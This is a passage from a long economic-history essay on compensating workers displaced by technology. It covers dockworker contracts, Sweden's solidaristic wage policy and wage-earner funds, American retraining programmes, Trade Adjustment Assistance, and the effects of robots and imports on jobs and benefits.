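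The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) and port employers reached a deal in January 2025, and union members approved it the next month. The contract, which lasts until 30 September 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated terminals. It lets employers introduce some semi-automated equipment, reportedly on condition that they add union jobs when they install new cranes. The ILA won a large pay rise and kept most of its power to protect jobs, whereas West Coast dockworkers in 1960 had accepted fewer jobs in return for money.

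### Why these unions could get a deal

Each union could cut off something its employers could not easily get elsewhere. Kagan draws a comparison with Europe, where Dutch dockworkers faced much the same machines. If they pushed costs too high, ships could go to Antwerp or Hamburg, and the workers' pay stayed close to that of Dutch factory workers. In Genoa, a union and the local government refused container cranes for years, and cargo for Milan went through other ports instead. The ILWU covered every large port on the West Coast of the United States, so shipping companies had no nearby alternative.

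Containers made the dockworkers' bargaining position even stronger. In the 1980s, a large container ship could cost $40 million to buy and up to $50,000 a day to run, so a strike by a few thousand people was very expensive. Miners lost bargaining power over the same period because their customers could switch to oil and gas. Telephone operators never had much bargaining power, since AT&T could replace a whole exchange at once.

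The dockworkers' closed register also meant that Davies Giddy's objection to helping the handloom weavers did not apply, because payments to men already on the list could not draw more people into the trade. Employers could also see from the register how many people they would have to pay, and for how long. The musicians' union had no list of people who had lost work to records, which may be one reason it paid for concerts.

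Finally, the machines have to save employers more than they pay in compensation. On the West Coast docks, the savings easily exceeded employers' payments into the fund. But employers did not necessarily bear the whole cost, since they could raise prices to cover a charge on cargo, coal or records.

These conditions have little to do with how badly a worker has been hurt. Casual dockworkers, unemployed miners and former cinema musicians had the least power to stop anything, and they received little or nothing. So did young people who would have worked on the docks if the register had stayed open. The West Coast agreement gave the men already in the job protection that the telephone operators never had, but it did so by closing the trade to newcomers, who had no vote on it.

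## Sweden's agreement on equal wages and retraining, 1938–1991

Swedish unions generally let employers install whatever machines they liked, without demanding payment in return as American dockworkers and miners did. From the 1950s, they relied on equal pay across firms and public help with moving and retraining to get displaced workers into better jobs.

LO, the main confederation of manual workers' unions, and SAF, the main employers' confederation, laid the basis for this on 20 December 1938 at Saltsjöbaden, a resort near Stockholm. They agreed on a procedure for disputes and on limits to strikes and lockouts that harmed outsiders. Employers had to tell the union before laying people off, but they kept the right to organise production as they chose. Both sides wanted to keep the government from regulating them, and until the 1970s it largely stayed out.

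### Why unions accepted machines

Svensson (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Restricted Swedish Model*, traces union leaders' support for labour-saving methods to the 1920s and to the industries that competed with foreign firms. Engineering firms sold at world prices, so raising wages faster than output per worker would lead to job losses. Employers in building and baking had no foreign competitors and could add wage rises to their prices. Soon after the First World War, wages in the exposed industries fell from about the same level as wages in the sheltered industries to about 80% of that level. Metalworkers then had to pay the sheltered industries' higher prices out of lower wages.

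Their union responded by trying both to raise output per worker in its own industry and to hold back pay in others. In 1922 its Stockholm branch asked LO to put the interests of the whole working class ahead of any one trade's wage claims. The union's leaders also came to support scientific management. After a government conference in 1928, a joint committee of unions and employers endorsed "rational rationalisation", a phrase that hid a disagreement inside LO. Many ordinary members kept opposing such methods long after their leaders had accepted them.

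Svensson takes his explanatory factors from the same history he is explaining, so their good fit is not a strong test of his explanation. Results for workers must have mattered too. *The Swedish Model* (2013), a report from the left-wing think tank Arena Idé, attributes the unions' acceptance of new technology to the higher pay and living standards that came with it.

### The plan of 1951

After the Second World War Sweden had more jobs than workers, and employers bid up wages and prices. The usual remedy was to ask unions for restraint. Gösta Rehn and Rudolf Meidner, two economists who worked for LO, proposed something else to its 1951 congress:

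1. The government keeps taxes high enough to restrain demand, so that a firm cannot cover a wage rise simply by charging more.
2. LO negotiates equal pay for equal work at every firm, however profitable the firm is.
3. Firms that cannot afford this wage become more efficient or close.
4. The government helps their workers to find jobs, retrain and move to firms that are expanding.

Suppose two firms each employ 100 people to do the same job. After paying its other costs and a normal return to its owners, Firm A can afford a wage of 12 and Firm B a wage of 8. If the union bargained with each firm separately, it might get those wages. Instead it asks both for 10, and Firm B closes.

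| | Separate wages | Common wage, all of B's workers move to A | Common wage, half of them move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at Firm A | 100 | 200 | 150 |
| Workers at Firm B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Out of work | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Total wages | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,500 |
| Extra profit at Firm A | 0 | 400 | 300 |
| Wages plus extra profit | 2,000 | 2,400 | 1,800 |

In the middle column, B's workers each gain 2 and A's original workers each give up the 2 they could have won. Total wages do not change, so A's owners get the whole gain of 400.

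In the last column, 50 people lose a wage of 8, and the two firms together produce less than before. At least 67 of B's workers have to move to A for combined output to rise, even if they are as productive there as the existing workers. Taxpayers cover part of the loss through benefits and training when too few workers move. The workers left without jobs bear the rest, which may include a house they cannot sell in a town that has lost its factory. Firm A gained from the common wage but has to contribute only its ordinary taxes.

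Svensson argues that A's workers would agree because their pay could rise even while it fell relative to other workers' pay. From 1960 to 1965, men in the car industry went from earning 22% more than the average man in manufacturing to 5% more, yet their real wages grew by 20%.

The plan required national wage bargaining, which employers had wanted before LO did. SAF hoped it would stop unions from trying to outdo each other's settlements, and exporters did not want to compete for scarce workers with firms sheltered from foreign competition. LO reluctantly joined the first central agreement in 1952. From 1956 the two federations routinely negotiated centrally, and LO's leaders came to see this as a way to equalise pay.

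### Wages and jobs

Pay did become much more equal. *Wage Policy and Restructuring* (Edin and Topel, 1997) reports that pay differences between the areas covered by LO's agreements shrank by two-thirds between 1965 and 1972. In 1968, a man paid more than 90% of men had hourly pay about 2.6 times that of a man paid more than only 10%. By 1984 the ratio was 2.0. In the United States it rose from about 2.9 in 1970 to about 4. Swedes were also getting more education, which would have narrowed pay gaps anyway, but Edin and Topel think the gaps narrowed too fast for education to explain all of the change.

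The economic historian Molinder (2019) found in *Wage differentials, economic restructuring and the solidaristic wage policy in Sweden* that pay differences were stable until the late 1960s. Union policy probably caused the rapid narrowing in the 1970s, but by then growth and structural change were slowing. If he is right, equal pay cannot have done much to push workers out of weak industries in the 1960s, when they were leaving fastest.

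Edin and Topel's evidence is also firmer for the later years. Between 1970 and 1990, a 10% larger pay rise in an industry went with about 5% fewer jobs for men. The relationship for the 1960s is much noisier, partly because their 1960 census sample was small. They found that men of all ages left shrinking industries such as textiles, so the adjustment did not depend only on young people choosing other trades. But the census figures follow age groups, not individuals, so they cannot show what a particular weaver earned afterwards. They also leave out women, who did much of the work in textile mills.

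Unemployment stayed around 2% in the late 1960s and early 1970s, which suggests that most people who lost a job found another. Retraining can explain little of this, because on average only about 0.5% of the labour force was in training between 1965 and 1975. Training and temporary relief jobs together never covered more than 2% of the labour force before 1975. Unemployment was low mainly because few people became unemployed, and the programmes mostly served people who were already unemployed. The programmes grew later, and by the mid-1980s Sweden was spending roughly 2% of its national income on active labour market policy.

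Other employers were hiring. Public services accounted for 96% of the growth in women's employment from 1971 to 1984. The public sector mattered less for men, but metal products and machinery employed 16.5% of them in both 1970 and 1990, while that industry's share in the United States fell from 16% to 8%. It was the kind of well-paid industry that Rehn and Meidner wanted to expand.

### Moving and retraining

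The government offered grants to people who moved for work, usually from the forests and small towns of the north to factories further south. *How effective are mobility subsidies in targeting the unemployed?* (Molinder, 2022) reports that as much as 1% of the population of the high-unemployment north moved with a grant in the 1960s. In Västernorrland, the northern county studied in the paper, recipients were disproportionately young, newly out of education, or from industries with good prospects. Many of them might have moved without a grant, and the people most likely to be unemployed were the hardest to reach.

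Migration between regions peaked in the 1960s because more jobs were disappearing in some regions and appearing in others. Molinder (2018), in *Why did Swedish regional net migration rates fall in the 1970s?*, found that people responded to local wages and vacancies about equally strongly throughout 1945–1985, whatever the policy of the time, so the plan does not explain the peak.

The policy was also unpopular in the places people were leaving. Northerners joked that AMS, the initials of the Labour Market Board, stood for *Alla Måste Söderut*, "everyone must go south". Around 1970 the government switched to subsidising jobs in the north. Molinder's 2017 thesis, *Interregional Migration, Wages and Labor Market Policy*, attributes the switch to the Social Democrats' falling rural vote and competition from the Centre Party. This fits a general point in *The Swedish Model* (Turner, 1986) that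 the costs of economic change fall on a few people while the benefits are spread over many, so the losers are easier to organise.

It is unclear whether training helped the people who took it. A 1991 survey that Edin and Topel cite found substantial earnings gains in some studies and none in others, and there is very little evidence from the 1960s, when the plan was supposedly working best. Researchers know more about the 1990s, when Sweden expanded its programmes to fight mass unemployment. Calmfors, Forslund and Hemström (2001), in *Does active labour market policy work?*, reviewed studies of these programmes and found hardly any sign that they made matching workers to jobs more efficient. Training did not seem to improve participants' chances of employment. Subsidised jobs helped some participants but displaced regular jobs. Calmfors and colleagues concluded that the programmes probably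 reduced both open unemployment and regular employment.

These results resemble many from American retraining, but they are not a fair test of the 1951 plan. Rehn and Meidner assumed that Firm A was short of workers, and few firms were short of workers in the 1990s.

### Excess profits and the wage-earner funds

LO's members could see that holding back their wage claims at successful firms had benefited those firms' shareholders. In practice the extra profit was smaller than the 400 in the example, because firms that needed workers paid more than the central agreement required. This "wage drift" made up about 45% of all wage increases. It gave A's workers some of the gain but undermined equal pay.

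On 27 August 1975, according to Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025), Meidner and his colleagues Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond presented a much more radical solution. LO's congress endorsed a version of it in 1976. Each year, larger companies would issue new shares worth 10–20% of their profits to funds that the unions controlled. No cash would leave the company, but the existing owners would hold a shrinking part of it. If a company's annual profit is a fraction *r* of its value and it issues a fraction *s* of that profit as shares, then after *t* years

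existing owners' share = 1 / (1 + *sr*)^*t*.

With *s* at 20% and profits at 10% of the company's value, the funds would own half the company after about 35 years, or after about 23 if profits were 15%. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* gives a similar range of 20 to 35 years. Meidner intended this result, and told a union magazine that "we cannot change society without also changing ownership".

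The leaders of the Social Democratic Party did not want the proposal. Westerberg (2022) describes in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists* how Prime Minister Olof Palme and Finance Minister Kjell-Olof Feldt weakened it before Parliament passed it in December 1983.

| | LO's proposal, 1976 | Funds of 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| How the funds got shares | Companies issued them | The funds bought them on the market |
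| Source of the money | 10–20% of profits, as shares | A 20% tax on profits above 500,000 kronor, and a payroll charge of 0.2% |
| Limit on ownership | None | 8% of the votes in a listed company for each of five funds |
| Duration | Indefinite | No new money after 1990 |

Employers campaigned against the funds anyway, and on 4 October 1983 between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched through Stockholm. Opposition in opinion polls had already risen from 38% to 57% between September 1981 and August 1982, while support fell from 27% to 15%. Westerberg thinks the campaign very probably contributed to this shift. New Politics blames the unions for being too centralised. The two explanations are compatible, since the original proposal gave power to union officials and no money to individual workers, who therefore had little reason to defend it. Even so, the issue did not decide the elections of 1982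 and 1985, which the Social Democrats won.

By the end of 1991 the five funds had about 20 billion kronor and owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock exchange. They had behaved much like ordinary investors, with slightly worse results. A new centre-right government abolished them that year and dispersed the money so that no later government could bring them back. About 6.5 billion kronor went into two venture capital companies, partly owned by the firms that had paid the profits tax, and most of the rest went to research. One of the companies, Bure, later invested heavily in private hospitals and schools. None of the money went to individual workers, and even Meidner's version had not included compensation for people who lost their jobs.

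### Why central bargaining broke down

In 1983 the engineering employers, including Volvo and Saab, left the central negotiations and signed a separate agreement with the metalworkers' union. The engineering employers and the metalworkers' union had done the most to build the system.

Employers complained, with some evidence, that central agreements underpaid skilled workers and made them hard to recruit. In 1968 a university graduate earned nearly 50% more than a similar person with only a secondary education, but by the early 1980s the difference was about 20%. The share of men in their early twenties who were studying had fallen by almost half. LO had gradually moved from equal pay for equal work, which Rehn and Meidner had wanted, towards equal pay for all work.

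New machines also changed what the metalworkers' union wanted. Members who programmed machine tools did work much like that of engineers, who earned more and belonged to a white-collar union. The metalworkers' union feared that these members would switch to the white-collar union. The 1983 agreement created a four-step pay ladder that rewarded skill and responsibility.

Another explanation, which Edin and Topel attribute to Richard Freeman and Robert Gibbons, is that LO could no longer deliver wage restraint. White-collar and public employees negotiated separately or had their own priorities, and in 1978 the municipal workers overtook the metalworkers as LO's largest union. Governments had also abandoned other parts of the plan. When shipyards, steelworks and textile mills failed in the late 1970s, the state subsidised them or took them over, and let demand grow instead of restraining it.

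These causes are hard to separate from employers' anger about the funds, since both disputes came to a head in 1983. But anger cannot explain why the metalworkers left too. The skills explanation seems the best account of the first break because it explains why both sides left. Politics probably mattered more to what SAF did next. LO and SAF still reached three central agreements in the late 1980s, but in 1990 SAF closed its central bargaining department. In 1991 it withdrew from the boards of government agencies, including the Labour Market Board, which ran the retraining programmes.

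## American retraining and adjustment programmes, 1962–2022

The United States began a national retraining programme in 1962, but it was smaller than Sweden's and had no plan for wages. Federal spending on training and employment programmes peaked at just over 0.4% of national income in the late 1970s (Mullin 2022, *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training*). Sweden was spending about 2% a decade later.

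### Automation and the 1962 training act

Americans worried about automation in the 1950s partly because unemployment did not fully return to its previous level after each recession. In 1955 a congressional subcommittee held nine days of hearings on automation. As Frazier (2025) describes in *Lessons From 1955*, the subcommittee's members thought companies that automated should take responsibility for displaced workers and their retraining. Congress did not make this a legal duty.

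Expert witnesses at these hearings, and at others in 1960, mostly denied that machines would cause lasting unemployment. One of them, Walter Buckingham of the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought the damage was just hard to see. *MDTA*, Kremen's history of the 1962 law, quotes his remark that the displaced worker is "the one who is not hired", rather than the one a company fires.

By February 1961, 5.4 million people were unemployed. The Manpower Development and Training Act, which President Kennedy signed in March 1962, offered up to a year of training and a living allowance for heads of families with work experience. The House had passed the bill by 354 votes to 62. Liberals and conservatives could both support retraining, though Kremen notes that union leaders gave it a low priority because they thought the main problem was weak demand. Senators removed a provision to pay moving expenses,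 which Sweden was paying to help people leave declining areas. Men mostly trained as machinists, mechanics and welders, and women for office work.

Officials soon found that many applicants under the Act had very little schooling, and as unemployment fell below 4% they moved the programme away from displaced workers and towards people who had never had steady work. Its successors repeatedly changed whom they targeted. Mullin cites a 2003 review that found consistent gains for poor adult women and discouraging results for poor young people. A 2016 review of the programmes that began in 1998 found that they helped adults in general but seemed to leave dislocated workers worse off.

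### Two views of the future of work

In March 1964 a group of writers, academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". The signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the student leader Tom Hayden and Gunnar Myrdal, who agreed with most but not all of it. The three revolutions were in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", meaning the combination of computers with self-regulating machines.

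The Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964) argued that automated machines could produce almost unlimited goods with less and less labour. But most people needed a job to buy those goods. As machines replaced workers, people would be able to buy less, which would put still more people out of work. The committee therefore wanted the government to guarantee everyone an adequate income as a right.

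As evidence that automation was displacing workers, the 1964 memorandum "The Triple Revolution" cited a rise in output per hour of over 3.5% a year since 1960, while unemployment stayed around 5.5%. By its calculation, private industry had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million new jobs of 1957–62 "through its own efforts". For the transition to an automated economy, it proposed at least $2 billion a year of public works, higher taxes on excess profits, and government licensing to control the speed of automation. It also called for unions to bargain for people who had already lost their jobs.

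Congress set up its own inquiry that August, the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included the car workers' leader Walter Reuther, the economist Robert Solow and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), they rejected the idea that work was running out and concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Technology largely determined who lost their jobs, but total demand determined how many people were unemployed and for how long.

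Their reasoning was based on simple arithmetic. To keep unemployment steady,

growth of output = growth of output per hour + growth of the labour force − fall in average hours.

Output per hour was rising by 2.8% a year across the whole economy, the labour force was about to grow by 1.9% a year, and working hours were falling by 0.3–0.4% a year. Output therefore had to grow by more than 4% a year to keep unemployment from rising. It had grown by only 2.4% a year from 1953 to 1960, when unemployment rose, but had since grown by over 4.5% a year.

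Congress cut taxes in 1964, and by early 1966 unemployment had fallen to about 4%. The Vietnam War also helped reduce unemployment, again by raising demand. This was evidence against the Ad Hoc Committee's claim that it was becoming ever harder to raise demand enough. The groups with the highest unemployment, including Black and unskilled workers, gained more than their share of the new jobs.

The commission did not think growth alone would be enough for everyone. It recommended public service jobs for people who could not find work, starting with 500,000 jobs at a cost of about $2 billion. It also wanted better unemployment insurance. Existing benefits replaced only about 35% of former earnings on average, compared with more than half in most of the European countries the commission had studied. It asked Congress to study a minimum income allowance for families who still had too little.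 Five members, including Reuther, complained that the report lacked urgency.

Congress funded public jobs in the 1970s that employed over 700,000 people at their peak in 1978. Critics complained that local governments used the money for posts they would have paid for anyway, and Congress abolished most of the jobs under President Reagan.

### The negative income tax

One form of minimum income was the negative income tax, which the economist Milton Friedman had proposed in 1962. A family with no income receives a guaranteed amount *G*. If it earns *Y*, the payment falls by a fraction *t* of its earnings:

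payment = *G* − *tY*.

Welfare officials at the time usually cut a family's benefits by a dollar for each dollar it earned, as English parishes had done under the Speenhamland scale. With *t* at 50%, the family would keep half of what it earned. The risk was that some people would work less, both because they had more money and because they kept only part of any extra earnings.

To measure how a negative income tax affected work, the federal government paid for four experiments, beginning in New Jersey in 1968. Researchers enrolled nearly 9,000 low-income families, randomly offered some of them a negative income tax for several years, and compared how much they worked with how much the rest did. In New Jersey, the guaranteed income ranged from 50% to 125% of the poverty line, and the tax rate, *t*, ranged from 30% to 70%.

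In 1985 the economist Philip Robins combined the results of the negative income tax experiments. On average, husbands cut their work by the equivalent of about two full-time weeks a year, wives and single mothers by about three, and teenagers by about four. Part of this reduction was probably unreported work, because families received larger payments if they reported lower earnings, but a permanent programme might have had larger effects than a temporary one. The experiments did not cause a mass withdrawal from work. They showed little about displacement, because researchers had chosen the families for their low incomes and not because machines had taken their jobs.

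In August 1969, before the results were in, President Nixon proposed a Family Assistance Plan that would have paid a family of four with no income $1,600 a year. The family could have earned $720 a year without losing any of this, and would then have lost 50 cents for each further dollar earned. A family earning $2,000 would have received $960, and payments would have stopped at earnings of $3,920. Unlike most existing welfare, the plan covered two-parent families in which the father had a full-time job.

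The House passed the Family Assistance Plan in April 1970 by 243 votes to 155, but it failed in the Senate Finance Committee. Conservatives thought it would discourage work, while the National Welfare Rights Organization, which represented people on welfare, wanted $5,500 a year for a family of four instead of the plan's $1,600. The sociologist Jill Quadagno has argued that Southern politicians also feared it would raise Black workers' wages. This is plausible, because $1,600 was far more than Southern states paid, and Southern Democrats had already fought federal benefits for the same reason in 1935. A second version failed in 1972. Congress kept only the part for old, blind and disabled people, who received a national minimum income from 1974, so healthy adults who lost their jobs still had no such guarantee.

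### Trade Adjustment Assistance

President Kennedy promised Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports, partly to win union support for cutting tariffs. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), by the former White House budget official Jacob Leibenluft, reports that the 1962 law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. In over six years, officials approved none of the 26 applications.

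Congress relaxed the test in 1974, so that imports only had to contribute importantly to the job losses. A group of workers, their union or their employer could petition the Department of Labor, which had 60 days to decide. If its investigator certified the group, each worker then applied for benefits. These eventually included training, income support after unemployment insurance ran out, and help with moving costs and health insurance. Workers over 50 who took a lower-paid job could instead receive wage insurance, which covered part of the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000.

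The number of workers certified depended heavily on politics. The department certified 1.3 million from 1975 to 1981, nearly 700,000 of them in 1980. Then Congress cut the allowances and the Reagan administration applied the rules more strictly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years. Congress expanded the programme again in 2009, making service workers eligible for the first time.

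Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) covered workers displaced by trade but not those displaced by machines. If a company moved a production line to Mexico, its workers could claim years of support, but if it bought robots to do the same work, they had only the ordinary programmes. The distinction was hard to apply fairly, since a factory might automate because it faced cheap imports. In *Making the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Work for the New Economy*, Curnin, Heintze and Johnson (2021) proposed extending TAA to workers displaced by technology, but Congress has not done so.

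The programme expired at the end of June 2022. The Department of Labor had to stop deciding petitions immediately, although people already receiving benefits could continue (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). The programme was still being phased out in December 2025 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Twenty-nine House Democrats introduced the *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* in March 2026 to revive it, and the bill was still in committee that September (LegiScan, 2026). In October four Democratic senators proposed the *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), a broader reform of unemployment insurance that includes "transition wages" for people in retraining.

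### Whether the assistance worked

The two best-known evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached opposite conclusions. For the Department of Labor, Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet (2012) compared participants with similar unemployed people who had claimed only ordinary unemployment insurance. Participants earned much less at first because many were in training. After four years their earnings had almost caught up, but they had not recovered what they had lost. Counting the cost of the services, D'Amico and Schochet estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant.

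This comparison is reliable only if the two groups started with the same prospects. Workers whose factory closed because of imports may have had worse prospects than other unemployed people of the same age and education. The study also covered the recession of 2007–09, when newly trained people were looking for work while jobs were scarce.

Benjamin Hyman (2018) avoided the first problem by using differences among the government's investigators. Some approved many more petitions than others in the same industry, so whether a group got help depended partly on who handled its case. If similar petitions reach strict and lenient investigators, then

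effect of approval = difference in workers' average earnings / difference in approval rates.

Hyman estimated that approval raised workers' earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, after they gave up roughly $10,000 while training. The gains shrank over time, but only in states where training was short. The estimate comes from comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. For example, if a lenient investigator approves 80% of petitions and a strict one 60%, and workers assigned to the lenient one earn $10,000 more on average, then the fifth of workers affected by the extra approvals must have gained an average of $50,000.

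Hyman's method deals better with hidden differences between workers, but it measures the effect on people with borderline cases, who may have gained more or less than the typical participant. His longer follow-up does not fully explain why the studies disagree, because the gains he found were largest in the early years. D'Amico and Schochet's comparison group probably had better prospects than the participants, which would have made TAA look worse than it was.

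Hyman and two colleagues later studied wage insurance by comparing workers just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Eligible workers earned about $18,000 more over four years, and the extra taxes they paid covered the programme's cost. Retraining, by contrast, requires older workers to give up months of pay when they have few years left to earn it back.

Even if Hyman is right, most of the people who needed help did not get it. Leibenluft cites an estimate of up to 2 million jobs lost to Chinese competition in the early to mid-2000s. From 2004 to 2006, TAA covered about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year began training. He thinks officials worried too much about helping the wrong people. He recommends better support for everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause, and extra help for workers displaced by AI. Workers in high-risk occupations could qualify automatically,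 and a tax on those who profit most from AI could help pay for it. He adds that it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker replaced by AI far more than a low-paid worker who lost a job for another reason.

### Robots, imports and the benefits that rose

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo measured how industrial robots affected American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. Areas with more of the industries in which robots were spreading, such as car-making, were more exposed. To separate the effect of robots from local conditions, they predicted each area's exposure from robot growth in the same industries in Europe. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%. That amounts to roughly 400,000 fewer jobs nationally, though this figure depends on assumptions about how much areas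 gain from each other's cheaper goods.

David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson used a similar method in *The China Syndrome* (2013). They compared areas that made goods such as furniture and toys, which China began to export in large quantities, with areas that made other things. To isolate China's own growth, they used its exports to other rich countries. If Chinese imports rose by $1,000 per worker in an area, the share of working-age people with factory jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points. Annual government payments per resident rose by about $58:

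| Type of payment | Increase per resident |
|---|---|
| Medical benefits | $18 |
| Social Security retirement pensions | $10 |
| Social Security disability insurance | $8 |
| Federal income assistance | $7 |
| Education and training assistance | $4 |
| Unemployment insurance | $3 |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance | $0.23 |
| All payments, including others | $58 |

Some of these estimates are imprecise, especially those for medical benefits and unemployment insurance. But disability payments clearly rose, and by over thirty times as much as payments from the programme Congress had created for this problem. The help was also small compared with the fall in household wages, which was about $550 per working-age adult.

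These results are for places, and people may have moved in or out. A 2014 study by Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Jae Song followed individual workers from 1992 to 2007. Compared with a similar worker in an industry with low exposure to Chinese imports, a worker in a highly exposed industry lost the equivalent of almost half a year's pay over those years and spent more time living mainly on disability benefits.

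Comparable evidence on benefits is more limited for job losses caused by robots than for those caused by imports. But someone who lost a factory job to a robot could turn to the same programmes, except Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

### Why disability insurance grew

Congress created disability insurance in 1956 for workers over 50 and extended it to younger adults in 1960. About 3 million disabled workers received it in 1990 and nearly 9 million in 2014.

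Disability benefits could continue until the retirement pension began, whereas unemployment insurance normally ran out after six months. They also brought public health insurance after two years, which mattered because most Americans got their cover from an employer. Many older factory workers had bad backs or weak hearts but could manage the job they already had. Once they lost it, the same condition could keep them from getting another. For this reason, the rules allowed officials to consider age, education and experience as well as health.

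In 1984 Congress had also made it easier to qualify for disability insurance, particularly for people with pain or mental illness. Autor and Mark Duggan found in 2003 that less educated workers had become much more likely to leave the labour force for disability insurance when local employers cut jobs. Benefits had come to replace a larger share of these workers' falling wages. Autor and Duggan estimated that these changes had lowered the official unemployment rate by about half a percentage point, because people on disability benefits do not count as unemployed.

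Displacement was only one reason for the growth. The large generation born after the Second World War was reaching the age when disability is common, and more women had worked long enough to qualify. The programme was also seriously flawed as a response to displacement, because very few recipients went back to work. Proving a disability could take many months of waiting and appeals, and recipients risked losing the benefit if they later earned too much.

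### Robots in Germany

Germany had about 7.6 robots per thousand workers in 2014, compared with 1.6 in the United States. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and colleagues compared German districts from 1994 to 2014 and found no effect of robots on total employment. Each robot eliminated about two factory jobs, or some 275,000 in all, but new service jobs offset these losses.

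Dauth and colleagues also used social insurance records to follow individual workers. Factory workers in the industries with the most robots were no more likely to lose their jobs than others. They tended to stay with the same employer, though many changed occupation. The factory jobs disappeared because companies hired fewer young people, just as Buckingham had told Congress. But machine operators with mid-level skills tended to lose earnings, while managers gained. The labour share also fell in districts with more robots.

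German workers had more say over how companies used the machines. Employees in all but the smallest workplaces can elect a works council, which represents them to management. Under a 1972 law, an employer with more than 20 workers must consult the council before making a fundamental change in production. If the change causes workers serious losses, the council can usually force the employer to negotiate a "social plan" with severance pay or retraining. This makes dismissing workers more expensive relative to moving them to other jobs. Unions often accepted lower pay or flexible hours in return for job guarantees, especially after 2004, when the metalworkers' union agreed to let more companies depart from the industry-wide contract.

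It is hard to know how much of the difference these institutions explain. Dauth and colleagues compared districts under the same national laws, so their main results cannot show what would have happened without works councils. German car and machinery exports were also booming for much of the period, which gave employers a reason to keep experienced workers. German apprenticeships, which teach a whole trade, may have made those workers easier to move to new tasks. But if exports alone had protected jobs, employers should have kept hiring young people too. Instead, they stopped hiring before they started dismissing workers, which fits the explanation that dismissal was costly. The West Coast dockworkers' agreement had a similar effect, but it covered one union's members, while the German rules covered most large employers.

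## Why governments and employers made concessions

Across the eight cases, some displaced workers got help as soon as they lost their work, others waited decades, and many never received any. The delays below are approximate because few trades disappeared on a particular date.

| Case | Work lost | Years until a major response | What workers got | Who paid | Did it reach the displaced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
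| Rural England | Hand spinning, winter threshing | 0, as poor relief already existed | Parish relief, cut back in 1834 | Local ratepayers | Often, but seldom the full loss |
| Luddites and weavers | Cropping, handloom weaving | No response by 1841, 33 years after the minimum-wage bill | Poor relief only | Local ratepayers | Only as paupers |
| Factory Acts and unions | Trades that the mills replaced | About 60 | Shorter hours, later legal unions | Mill owners, workers' families | No |
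| German and British insurance | No single trade | No clear starting date | Sickness, accident and old-age insurance; unemployment insurance in Britain | Workers, employers, taxpayers | Germany no; Britain for 15 weeks in some trades |
| New Deal | Telephone operating, sharecropping | About 15 for operators | Pensions, unemployment insurance, union rights | Employers, workers, taxpayers | Some operators, hardly any sharecroppers |
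| American union deals | Music, mining, dock work | 16 for cinema musicians, 0 for dockworkers | Royalties, welfare funds, retirement pay | Employers and their customers | Registered dockworkers yes, most others no |
| Sweden | Textile, forest and other jobs | 0, as the plan came first | Retraining, moving grants, equal pay | Taxpayers, workers at profitable firms | Partly; most found other jobs |
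| American retraining | Factory jobs | About 7 | Training, allowances | Taxpayers | A minority |

In three cases help came without delay, and each time the arrangement was in place before most of the work disappeared. Workers who needed a new law usually waited 15 years or more. The American training act of 1962 took less time, but officials soon redirected it towards people who had never had steady work.

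Machine owners rarely paid the full cost of the concessions. They came closest under the American union deals, though they could pass the charges on records, coal or cargo to their customers. Most of the laws helped people who still had jobs. British unemployment insurance was an exception because it paid unemployed men in the insured trades regardless of why they had lost their jobs.

Workers who protested more did not reliably get more help. Handloom weavers petitioned for decades and got nothing, while hand spinners protested much less and could draw relief. Threshers rioted for a few months and got rid of many threshing machines.

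Eight cases are too few to settle what causes a concession, so most tests of the usual explanations use evidence about voting rights, working hours or taxes instead.

### Fear of revolt

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that European elites facing revolt gave people the vote because nobody would have trusted them to keep making payments instead. Revolts are hard to organise and don't last, so once the threat has passed, the elite has no reason to keep paying. The vote is harder to take back, and it lets poorer people set taxes themselves.

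In their model, revolution is possible only in some years, and the chance of such a year is *q*. Let *n* be a poor person's yearly income without transfers, *d* the income with the highest transfers that taxes can fund, and *r* the income after a revolution, which destroys part of the country's wealth. People value next year's income at a fraction *β* of this year's. The poor will settle for transfers without the vote only if

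*d* − *β*(1 − *q*)(*d* − *n*) ≥ *r*.

The subtracted term is what they expect to lose in quiet years, when the elite stops paying. If the left side is smaller than *r* but *d* is larger than *r*, the elite can prevent a revolution only by extending the vote.

Suppose the poor receive 50 a year without transfers (*n*), 70 with transfers (*d*) and 60 after a revolution (*r*), and the discount factor (*β*) is 0.9. If revolution is possible in one year out of five, the promise of transfers is worth 55.6 a year, less than the 60 from revolution, so the elite has to give up power. If revolution is possible in three years out of five, the promise is worth 62.8, and the elite can keep power by paying transfers.

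The dividing line in this example is at *q* = 0.44, but it is less sharp than in the formula because people who expect to gain the right to vote in the next crisis may accept a payment in this one. Acemoglu and Robinson later published a correction to their main proposition, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) comments on that correction.

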